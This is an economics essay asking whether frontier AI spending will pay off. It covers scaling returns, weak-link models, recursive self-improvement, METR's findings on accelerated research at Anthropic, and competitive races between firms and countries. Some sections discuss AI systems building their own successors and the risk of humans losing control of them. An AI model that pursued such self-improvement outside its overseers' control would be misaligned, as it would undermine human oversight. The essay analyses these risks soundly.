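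The benefits may also arrive late. Companies have to retrain staff and reorganise work before they benefit from a new technology, so productivity can stagnate or fall before it rises. Economists call this pattern the J-curve. Acemoglu cites a prediction that its flat part lasts at least twenty years for digital technology, which is longer than a developer with five-year computing contracts can wait.

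Martens and Ord draw on the same 2020 scaling law. Ord says it shows sharply diminishing returns, which is the better description, at least for prediction error, because doubling the compute in his formula reduces the error by about 3%. Martens says it shows constant returns to scale, because performance keeps improving as long as developers enlarge the model, the data and the compute together, but economists normally use that phrase when doubling every input doubles the output.

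### Weak links

Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti think most of the economy works like Amodei's air force, which gains little from more pilots once it has run out of planes. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models production as a set of interdependent tasks, where the scarcest task, or "weak link", limits total output.

The strength of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Below 1, every task is essential. Suppose that AI makes some tasks free and unlimited, that these tasks account for a share s of the economy's output, and that nothing else changes. Total output is then multiplied by

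(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

Software accounts for about 2% of US output. Jones and Tonetti use one third as a rough share for all cognitive work, equal to half of all labour income. The table adds a case in which AI does almost everything.

| σ | Software (2%) | Cognitive work (33%) | Almost everything (95%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1.01 times | 1.19 times | 3.6 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times | 20 times |
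| 0.75 | 1.06 times | 3.4 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. At that value, unlimited free software would raise output by only about 1%, and unlimited free cognitive work would raise it by less than a fifth. Most of the gain comes only once AI does nearly everything. As the table shows, this conclusion depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured for an economy full of capable AI.

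Even if weak links limited the gain to a fifth of world output, the social return would be very large, at roughly $20 trillion a year. The private return is more doubtful. In the model, when σ is below 1 and a task becomes abundant, its price falls faster than its quantity grows, so its share of income shrinks towards zero. AI developers could therefore make cognitive work plentiful, only for most of the money to go to whatever is still scarce.

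In the same paper, Jones and Tonetti estimated that productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87% lower if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, even if machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. The exact figure deserves caution because they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out when each task was automated, which they call "heroic measurement". But the estimate suggests that a new model is worth most when it can do work that no machine could do before.

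Past technology gives some reason to expect slow growth. The economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) quotes Jones's observation that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet income per person in the United States has kept growing at about 2% a year.

AI might not follow that pattern. Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. If machines improve at the pace typical of American business since 1950, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be if growth continued at its present rate. If machines across the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income explodes before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Some critics think even the fast case is too slow. The blog Bayesian Investor (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year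 by 2040, on the view that automation will come sooner than Jones allows.

The rise in the Remote Labor Index fits the faster future better, but the index covers only work done on a computer. It can't show how soon AI will help a patient with dementia through a confused night or rewire a renovated building, which are among Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may still do for decades.

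Weak links may also cause the harms to arrive sooner. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that breaking one link can damage a whole chain, so someone who used AI to hack the financial system could do great harm long before AI had transformed the economy.

### From test scores to income

Even for remote work, a test score does not translate directly into sales. Half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index cost $200 or less, but the average was over $600, so a few expensive projects account for most of the total value of about $144,000. If the 41.3% of projects that Claude Fable 5.2 completed were typical in price, professionals would have charged about $59,000 for them. If they were the cheapest ones, professionals would have charged under $20,000, or less than 14% of the total. An AI developer would probably earn less than either figure, since customers expect AI to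 cost less than a professional.

The customer also has to find out which projects succeeded. Trained evaluators checked every result for the index. A company that used the same agent would have to pay for that checking, including the time its staff spent checking the 59% of projects that failed. The index also excludes projects that require talking to the client, as many paid jobs do.

A new model can do much better than its predecessor on one test and no better on another. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at 2.5 times the per-token price of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the two models scored the same on its broad index of intelligence. Astra used fewer tokens, but not few enough to make up for the higher price. On an index of coding work, it scored two points higher at about the same cost per task. Customers whose work resembled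 the broad index would have paid more for the same quality, though those with hard mathematics to do may have gained a lot.

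## The case that the largest return is faster AI research

A model can repay its developer through sales and by doing research that makes the next model cheaper to build. In the four-model example, the third model under the late jump cost $10 billion and added only $0.2 billion in value. If it could also do enough research to cut the cost of the fourth model from $100 billion to $80 billion, a developer that was going to build the fourth anyway would gain $20.2 billion from the third, about twice what it cost. Under equal gains, the same saving is worth nothing, because the fourth model adds only $2 billion and isn't worth building even for $80 billion.

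The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, described an extreme version of this idea in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

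His conclusion doesn't follow without an estimate of how large each improvement is. If a machine designs a successor that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, and the gains keep halving, no machine in the series will be more than about 21% better than the original.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) used the term "returns on cognitive reinvestment" for how much further improvement each improvement in AI produces. A developer, or an AI system itself, invests in more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. That investment yields problem-solving work, some of which goes into building larger, faster or better-designed minds.

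Yudkowsky illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. The reaction grows if the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to, called k, is above 1, and dies away if it is below 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because a small share of the neutrons came out late. With the same k and no late neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

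Delay matters in AI too, though he didn't claim that minds behave like uranium. An AI system that improves by rewriting its own software can use the gain at once to improve itself further, whereas one that needs new chip factories has to wait for people to build them.

Yudkowsky called the case where k is below 1 the "intelligence fizzle". In this case, an AI system that puts w units of work into improving itself gets back only the logarithm of w. If w is a million and the logarithm is to base ten, the system gets back 6 units, and reinvesting those raises the return to just 6.000003. Engineers might be able to build an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of copies would achieve little more than one, so it wouldn't be worth the money. Chipmakers would then have less reason to build new factories. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up economic growth without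 any single system mattering much. If k is far above 1, the first system to earn a lasting return on its own improvement quickly gets far ahead of the others.

Yudkowsky wanted each side to write its expected returns as a curve because people were arguing from loose historical analogies. A curve that shows how much work each gain in intelligence takes also implies what the past should have looked like, so people can test it against the historical record.

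Yudkowsky's evidence against the fizzle came from human evolution. If each gain in intelligence took ten times the effort of the one before, evolution should have needed about ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it did not. He added that farming, science and computers all arose although no one could enlarge or speed up their own brain. An AI system could do both, so he expected it to improve much faster than human societies have.

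He admitted that his short version of the evolutionary argument was "incredibly oversimplified". There is no agreed scale on which the two steps between species are equal, and the time each step took is a poor measure of how difficult it was. Natural selection also works so differently from engineering that a step that was easy for natural selection may be hard for engineers, or the reverse.

Chess programs, which Yudkowsky lists among the evidence in this debate, fit the fizzle more easily because they need exponentially more computing for equal gains in rating. Suppose each doubling of a program's speed adds 50 rating points. After ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the computing, the program would score about 95% against an opponent it used to match. Whether that is a good return depends on what winning is worth. Chess is also weak evidence about feedback, since human programmers made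 the improvements and the programs' skill did not help design their successors.

### When an AI project should work on itself

In *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, Ben Hoffman asked when an AI project gains more from improving itself than from selling its work. Even a system that is very good at improving itself will fall behind if a rival can progress faster by earning money and buying improvements.

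In his model, a project's intelligence depends on software S, which the project has to write for itself, and hardware H, which it can buy:

intelligence = S^α × H^β.

The exponents α and β are elasticities, so 1% better software raises intelligence by α%. The project puts part of its effort into software and sells the rest of its work to pay for hardware. Intelligence grows fastest when the share of effort that goes into software is

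α / (α + β).

If α is 0.6 and β is 0.2, the project should spend three-quarters of its effort on its own software. The price of hardware doesn't appear in the formula because a project that can buy chips cheaply will already have many of them, so one more adds proportionately less. Percentage growth slows over time if the exponents sum to less than 1, stays constant if they sum to 1, and accelerates without limit if they sum to more than 1.

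Hoffman also considered projects run for profit. A project that pays investors part of its income should divide its remaining effort in the same way. A project that borrows can buy hardware with the money but not the software, so the more it borrows, the more of its own AI's effort should go to research. This resembles what AI developers now do. Investors supply much of the money for computing, and OpenAI announced in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months.

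Anthropic's October prospectus centers on a similar plan, which Mowshowitz describes as "closing the loop". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the phrase for a stage in which agents can build and train models. In its account, agents can now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. It dates the later stage "20XX?", so investors who buy shares because of this plan don't know when it might pay off.

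### Two feedback loops

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turned the question about k into one that researchers can partly answer with data. They asked when AI progress would reach self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that it would keep speeding up even if staff numbers, training compute and other outside inputs stopped growing. Fully automating AI research would not guarantee this, because ideas could become harder to find faster than AI became better at finding them.

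Their basic model has two feedback loops. In one, existing algorithms affect how easily researchers find better ones. Past discoveries can help, but they also use up the easy improvements. In the other loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Let

- s be the percentage by which 1% better algorithms directly raise the pace of improvement,
- c be the percentage by which 1% better algorithms raise AI capability, and
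- r be the percentage by which 1% more capable AI raises the pace of improvement.

Multiplying c by r gives the strength of the loop through AI. Progress accelerates by itself if

s + c × r > 1.

The threshold is 1 because percentage growth slows if algorithms become twice as efficient and improvements then arrive less than twice as fast. Similarly, a savings balance that doubles needs to earn twice as much interest to keep growing at the same percentage rate. In industries from farming to semiconductors, s is well below 1, so any acceleration has to come from the loop through AI.

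For example, suppose s is 0.5, c is 2, and algorithms take a year to become twice as efficient. The table shows how long later doublings take for two values of r.

| r | s + c × r | 1st doubling | 5th doubling | 10th doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 12 months | 16 months | 22 months |
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 12 months | 9 months | 6 months |

AI helps with research in both cases, and after the first year they would be hard to tell apart. In the lower row, doubling times shrink steadily enough that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 15 years. No real quantity becomes infinite, so one of the three numbers would have to fall before then.

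### The 15% threshold

To find out which side of the threshold AI research is on, Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They estimated that each one-point gain in a model's score has to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

In past research, algorithms became about three times as efficient each year while staff and experimental computing also roughly tripled. To keep algorithms improving at the same percentage rate, research effort therefore has to double each time their efficiency doubles. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. If staff and computing stay fixed, that gain alone must double research effort, so each point must raise it by roughly 15% (nearer 17% with exact compounding).

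Cunningham and colleagues put the actual productivity gain at about 9% for each point that a model's score rises. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded.

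At 9%, doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises research effort about 1.5-fold. Research effort would have to double to keep progress from slowing, so progress slows unless the developer adds people or chips. If the figure were 20%, the same 4.5 points would raise effort about 2.3-fold, and the next doubling would come sooner.

The gap between 9% and 15% is smaller than the uncertainty in either number. The fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. Another survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain would be about 4% a point. But the current figure could also be higher than 9%, because an average over 16 points would not show a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the current figure would be about 19%, above the 15% threshold. The threshold could be lower too. Cunningham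 and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. At that rate, if research inputs still only tripled, a gain of about 7% a point would be enough.

A different method suggests that the threshold is harder to reach. An older estimate is that one extra point of capability is worth as much to a developer as running 15% to 30% more copies of its AI. More copies help research only to the extent that AI is an important part of it, which the paper measures by AI's share of research spending. If the figure is 30%, AI would have to account for about half of all research spending for an extra point to raise research productivity by 15%. If it is 15%, even spending the whole research budget on AI would barely be enough. Nobody outside the companies knows AI's actual share, though Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low.

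The 15% threshold also leaves out the money that a better model brings in. One extra point takes about 15% more training compute if algorithms stay the same. So if it raised a developer's revenue by more than about 15%, sales alone could pay for faster and faster growth in computing. This is Altman's claim about value in another form. In a longer version of the model, the effects of research and revenue add up. A point that raised research productivity by 9% and revenue by 7% would be enough, since

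6.5 × 0.09 + 6.5 × 0.07 = 1.04,

where 6.5 is the elasticity of capability with respect to compute on their scale. Neither gain would be enough alone. The sum assumes that the developer can reinvest in proportion to its revenue without pushing up the price of chips, and Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated it from data.

### How the loop could stall

A burst of faster research can end even after AI research has passed the threshold. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process to almost nothing halves the total from 100 units to about 50, and further gains depend on people improving the other process. Some improvements are also limited. If a program uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, research can make it at most twice as fast on that chip.

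The compute needed for experiments may be a tighter limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research compute went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs. Better AI might choose experiments more wisely and need fewer of them. But if it still has to test most ideas with as much compute as before, extra intelligence would help little without extra chips.

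For investors, the most important weakness in this case may be the difference between narrow and broad capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues define narrow capabilities as those that help improve algorithms, and broad ones as those that raise economic output. Only the narrow ones feed back into faster AI research. AI could therefore improve rapidly at tasks with easily checked answers, such as making a program run faster, but much less at the messier work many customers need. The researchers think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, though a narrow system might also discover a way of learning that quickly makes it useful elsewhere.

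### Evidence from inside the companies

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has examined AI research inside a leading company more closely than any other outside group. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

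*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR guessed AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. But its estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 times when it included models from other companies.

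Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

The assessment measures progress per year, whereas the economic argument depends on progress per dollar. If Anthropic improved its models twice as fast while spending twice as much a year on research, the next model would arrive sooner but cost the same. The result also doesn't show whether AI research has passed the 15% threshold, which concerns what would happen if computing and staff stopped growing. An AI system could double the pace of progress once, and progress could then slow again as the easy ideas ran out. Even so, a doubling that came mostly from AI is strong evidence that the loop now matters, at least for well-specified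 tasks.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that, when assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the company's agents completed 46% without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. It also reports that the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which comes to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. OpenAI's own cost of running the models may be well below list price. Some researchers used as much as $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

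The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code for inference. The overall success rate covers only the work that people gave to agents. As researchers learn what agents are good at, they will probably assign them more of it, which would raise the success rate even if the agents stayed the same. OpenAI's earlier post from September, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), warned that overall progress would probably not keep up with the company's measures of coding and experiments, because research has many potential bottlenecks. People still chose the research priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

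Results from tests of how well AI does research by itself are just as uneven. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but solve few complex debugging problems. The models' judgement may be improving. When Anthropic compared research decisions in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But another study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found weaknesses in choosing ideas and carrying them out. Test questions also differ from the problems that come up in training a real model.

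These results are compatible because AI can speed up research a great deal by running experiments and writing code while people still set the priorities and judge the results. If such tasks made up half of a researcher's job and AI did them instantly, she could get at most twice as much done until AI also took over some of the other half. Figures from Anthropic fit this pattern. Its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and surveyed staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity, but METR found that the models were improving only about twice as fast. These figures cover different periods, and staff surveys are unreliable. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

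### Why faster research may not raise profits

Faster research raises a developer's profits most if its rivals don't speed up too. Suppose a developer releases two models a year that cost $8 billion each. Each new model brings in an extra $2 billion a month until rivals match it six months later, so it earns $12 billion and makes a $4 billion profit. AI then doubles the speed of research and halves the cost of each model for any developer that has it.

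| Who speeds up | Models a year | Cost of each | Months until rivals match it | Yearly profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 2 | $8 billion | 6 | $8 billion |
| Only this developer | 4 | $4 billion | 6 | $32 billion |
| Everyone | 4 | $4 billion | 3 | $8 billion |
| Only its rivals | 2 | $8 billion | 3 | −$4 billion |

If this developer alone speeds up its research, its profit quadruples. If every developer does, each model costs half as much but also earns half as much, so the developer still makes $8 billion a year, while its customers get new models twice as often. The result would be better for developers if each improvement were worth more than the last or if faster research opened up new markets, and worse if the cost of a model didn't fall.

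How far the gains spread depends partly on secrecy. Hoffman argued that if projects share or license their algorithms, anyone can assemble a leading AI system and a single winner is unlikely. If they keep their algorithms secret, the leader may pull ahead. Anthropic's reason for removing evidence from METR's report suggests that the company believes its methods would be valuable to rivals. But secrecy doesn't stop several companies from using AI to speed up their own research, and OpenAI's figures show that it is doing this too.

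Society's return could be much larger than the developers', or much smaller. OpenAI hopes that automated research will make advanced AI cheaper for people worldwide and help to solve safety problems. But faster progress in capabilities gives governments and researchers less time to prepare safeguards, and Anthropic acknowledges that AI that fully builds its own successors might increase the risk of people losing control of it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. A developer that considers only its own profit would ignore most of this risk.

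Developers have a reason to automate research even if they expect the gains to cancel out, as the bottom row of the table shows. A developer that holds back while its rivals speed up goes from a profit of $8 billion a year to a loss of $4 billion. Automating its own research would therefore be worth $12 billion a year to it, although developers as a group would earn no more than before.

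## The case that competition drives the spending

Competition can push a developer to automate its research even when developers as a group gain nothing, and it may drive all of the developer's AI spending in the same way. On this view, companies keep investing because they would lose more by falling behind than by overspending. Each company's decision can be sound even if the industry earns a poor return, so heavy investment does not show that companies expect the industry to earn a good one.

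### Two firms and one market

Suppose two firms share a market that will yield $120 billion in profit before development costs. Each can spend $50 billion on a better model or hold back. If only one spends, it wins nearly all the customers and takes $115 billion of that profit. The table shows what a firm earns after paying for its own model, in billions of dollars.

| | Rival holds back | Rival spends |
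| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm holds back | 60 | 5 |
| Firm spends | 65 | 10 |

The two firms face a prisoner's dilemma. Each is $5 billion better off spending, whatever its rival does, so both spend and each earns $10 billion instead of the $60 billion it would have earned if neither had spent.

To each firm, this looks like a decent investment, because spending $50 billion brings in $55 billion more than holding back would, a return of 10%. But all of that $55 billion comes from its rival. Together the firms spend $100 billion, and the market is still worth $120 billion, so the spending brings the industry no extra revenue.

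The firms spend only because the $55 billion at stake exceeds the $50 billion cost. If customers left more slowly, so that a firm that held back alone kept $15 billion instead of $5 billion, the stake would fall to $45 billion and both firms would hold back.

A firm also has less at stake when its lead is short. Suppose profits arrive evenly over the life of the market, and a firm that held back can catch up for free halfway through. A firm that spends alone then earns $37.5 billion after costs, which is less than it would have earned if it had held back too. With these numbers, spending pays only if the lead lasts for about 91% of the market's life.

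If catching up costs $25 billion, a firm's best choice depends on what its rival does. If the rival holds back, the firm should too, because it earns $60 billion that way and only $37.5 billion by spending. If the rival spends, the firm should spend at once, because it earns $10 billion that way and only $7.5 billion by catching up later. Two firms that trusted each other would therefore hold back, but without that trust both might spend for fear that the other will.

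Spending can also enlarge the market. If two new models raised total profit to $240 billion, each firm would earn $70 billion after costs, and both would be better off than before the race. The industry recovers its $100 billion only if total profit rises to at least $220 billion. But the firms would spend either way, so an outsider can't infer the industry's return from their spending.

### Patent races and pre-emption

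Economists have long studied similar contests over patents. Suppose a patent is worth $100 billion, entering the race costs $20 billion, and every entrant is equally likely to win. With four firms in the race, each expects to win $25 billion, for a profit of $5 billion. That profit attracts a fifth firm, and each firm then expects to win $20 billion and only break even. The fifth firm's expected winnings come entirely from the other four. Its entry helps society only if it speeds up the invention or makes it more likely to succeed.

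A patent race ends when somebody wins the patent, but AI developers get no such protection. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, cite the claim, from an internal Google memo leaked in 2023, that frontier developers had "no moat", or nothing to stop a rival from overtaking them. Woodward and Rogoyski think this keeps the race going indefinitely. If so, developers must pay again to compete in each generation of models, and the winner gets only a temporary lead.

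Pre-emption means investing early to stop a rival from getting a technology first. In 1982 the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed why an established firm may pay more for a new technology than a newcomer would. Suppose a monopolist earns $120 billion, and a newcomer with the technology would push prices down until each firm earned $40 billion. The newcomer would pay up to $40 billion for the technology, but the monopolist would pay up to $80 billion to keep the newcomer from getting it. Google's search business may be in a similar position, since people can now ask a chatbot many of the questions they used to type into a search engine. If so, part of the return on Google's AI spending is search income it would otherwise have lost, and its accounts can't show that as a gain from AI.

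Developers also spend sooner to get ahead of rivals. Chips improve every year, so a firm without rivals might wait for better ones. But as Amodei told Patel, developers have to build or reserve data centres a year or two ahead. One that waits until it is sure of demand may find that others have taken the capacity.

### What executives have said

On the July results call of Google's parent company (Alphabet, 2024), an analyst asked whether the industry might be building too much capacity. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, replied that for Google "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". He added that surplus infrastructure would last a long time and have other uses within the company.

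He soon justified the spending by existing demand rather than the risk of missing out. When Alphabet raised its planned capital expenditure for 2025 to $85 billion, he said it needed the money to keep up with cloud customers, Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported that July. Alphabet plans to spend as much as $205 billion in 2026. Lake (2026), in *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI*, reports that Porat expected another significant increase in 2027. In October 2026, Porat said, "By the time you need it, it's too late."

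*It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble* (Lazarus, 2025) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September 2025 that a collapse in AI investment was "definitely a possibility". He said misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but he saw a greater risk in building on the assumption that superintelligence (AI that outperforms people) was five years away and having it arrive in three.

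Zuckerberg's argument needs two numbers that he did not give, the chance of an early arrival and the cost of being late. Suppose being late would cost Meta $1 trillion and building too early would waste $200 billion. If p is the chance of an early arrival, building fast is better on average if

1,000p > 200(1 − p),

which requires p to be above about 17%. If being late would cost only $200 billion, p would have to be above 50%. Much of the cost of being late would also be income that went to Meta's rivals instead, so even a correct calculation for Meta would say little about the return to the industry.

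Chris Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, predicted that the boom would end in massive "capital destruction" as cheaper Chinese models won customers. Porat answered that if demand was strong enough to leave Alphabet short of capacity, it was illogical to think the company could not earn a return. The shortage seems real, since Alphabet told investors in July 2026 that it would rent more capacity from other companies and accept a slightly lower margin, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

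A shortage doesn't guarantee a return, though, because a company can also sell out by charging less than its costs. Google's cloud business is profitable, with an operating profit of $8.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than triple the figure a year earlier. But most of the cost of this year's chips will appear in later years' accounts, and some of the demand for cloud computing comes from AI developers that are part of the same competition.

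Executives may also spend to keep their jobs. Sergey's *Will all this AI investment pay off?* cites the technology analyst Ben Thompson's view that chief executives who don't invest in AI "will get fired today", whether or not the investment pays off. This argument is less convincing in 2026, because investors have started to object to the spending. Alphabet's shares fell more than 6% the day after it raised its spending plan in July. In October the rating agency S&P changed its outlook on Meta's debt to negative, citing uncertainty about capital spending.

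### Who can afford to be wrong

Large cloud companies can afford to overbuild more easily than AI developers can. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, notes that a company with a global cloud platform and a profitable digital business can spread its fixed costs over many services. It can also rent out chips it doesn't need. In the two-firm example, suppose a cloud company could recover $30 billion of its $50 billion investment this way, and its rival could later catch up for free. The investment would pay off if the lead lasted at least 36% of the market's life, compared with 91% for a developer that recovered nothing.

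A developer with too much computing capacity can still use it for research. Amodei told Patel that if demand falls short, the company trains stronger models but makes a loss, because those models don't cover the current year's costs. Zuckerberg said Meta could survive a bust, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic depend on continuing to raise money, partly under economic conditions they don't control.

The cloud companies' advantage would shrink in a general downturn, when many of them would have spare chips at once and rental prices would fall. Marciniak compares the AI boom with the telecoms boom of the 1990s. Listed American telecoms companies raised their annual capital expenditure from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then cut it to $49 billion by 2002. WorldCom and Global Crossing failed, but the industry's fibre-optic cables carried the later internet. AI chips lose their value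 much faster than fibre, but profitable companies are paying for much of the AI boom out of their own income, so they are better protected than the indebted telecoms firms were.

Some cloud companies are less well protected. *Apple, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Oracle spent $28.5 billion on data centres and equipment in three months and has had to offer lenders yields of 7% to almost 9%. Even Alphabet now needs outside money. Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that the company's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 was 121% of the cash its operations produced, and that it sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes.

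### Rivalry between countries

Governments have their own reasons to fund AI. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to get licences before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it temporarily disabled both models for everyone. Companies and public bodies in allied countries lost access without warning.

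A government can justify paying for an AI system that would never make a profit, even if foreign models are cheaper, because access to those models could be cut off. Suppose losing access would cost the country $20 billion, and there is a 10% chance of it each year. Protection against that loss would then be worth about $2 billion a year.

That would not keep a country at the frontier for long. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading models multiplies by between 2 and 3.5 each year. At that rate, a budget that covers one leading model today would cover at most a sixteenth of one in four years, and possibly less than a hundredth. They conclude that most countries can't keep up in training models, but can run them on their own hardware, pool resources with neighbours and negotiate guaranteed access.

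Open-weight models, which anyone can download, offer another fallback. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, broke all the way through a simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts. The strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. That gap may justify a government paying for access to a better model for its cyber defence, but it would hardly justify the cost of training one.

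The two leading countries are in a position closer to the two-firm dilemma. Each may fund AI because it fears falling behind the other, even if their efforts largely cancel out. The benefits to a government include military security, which makes the harm from falling behind harder to measure and easier to exaggerate.

### Companies that spent less

Apple is the clearest example of a large technology company that stayed out of the race to build data centres. In the financial year ending in September 2026, it cut its capital expenditure from $12.7 billion to $9 billion, less than 2% of its revenue. MacDailyNews' *Apple’s capital-light AI strategy propels free cash flow to $136.1 billion* (2026) reports that its free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure, rose 38%. *Apple Q4 financials* (Evans, 2026) quotes an analyst's calculation that Apple produced more free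 cash flow than Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon combined.

That comparison overstates Apple's advantage, because any large investment reduces free cash flow at first, even one that later pays off. But Apple's revenue also rose 15%, so investing less hasn't yet hurt its sales.

Apple still pays for AI, mostly through research, licences and rented computing. Its research and development spending rose 32% to $45.8 billion, partly because of AI infrastructure. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models would be based on Google's Gemini models, for which Apple reportedly pays about $1 billion a year. Apple can do this because it sells devices and other companies have spent heavily on models it can license. A company whose main product is a frontier model cannot rely on licensing another company's model.

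The race has also raised Apple's costs. AI developers' demand has driven up the price of memory chips, which is the main reason Apple expects its gross margin to fall from 47.9% to between 45% and 46% in the last quarter of 2026. Apple would be in a much weaker position if the companies that supply its AI models kept their best models for their own products.

Companies that fell slightly behind have also done better than the two-firm example suggests. In July 2026 analysts asked Pichai whether Google had given up the frontier to OpenAI and Anthropic, and he conceded that it was behind in coding, according to The Next Web's *Google is not losing the AI race*. Google's cloud revenue still rose 82% that quarter. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models fell somewhat behind competitors in the third quarter, yet its revenue grew 45% in three months. In the example, the firm that holds back alone loses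 nearly all its customers, which didn't happen to either company. But both kept investing heavily, so their results don't show what would happen to a developer that skipped a whole generation of models.

Amodei has argued for more restraint than some of his competitors show. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO sees a looming economic risk* reported that in December 2025 he described a "cone of uncertainty" around buying computing capacity far in advance. Two months later, Patel suggested to him that a trillion dollars of computing a year would be worth having if a competitor was buying that much. Amodei agreed there would be some gain, but said the buyer might go bankrupt before it could benefit. He said Anthropic had bought enough capacity to do well if demand was strong, but not enough for another tenfold rise in revenue.

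This is cautious by the industry's standards. Amodei also said that Anthropic was buying computing power in amounts comparable to the biggest players. By October 2026, Mowshowitz put Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, about twelve years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. The threat of bankruptcy may have limited how much Anthropic bought, but it has not stopped the company from competing.

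### Slowing down together

Anthropic says it would be good for the world to be able to slow or pause frontier AI, but that one company can't do this alone. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports the company's June 2026 argument that a pause by one company would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going. TechCentral.ie reports that a real pause would need several companies, especially in the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could check. Mowshowitz finds the same position in Anthropic's prospectus, except that Anthropic will, on its own, have outside evaluators work inside the company.

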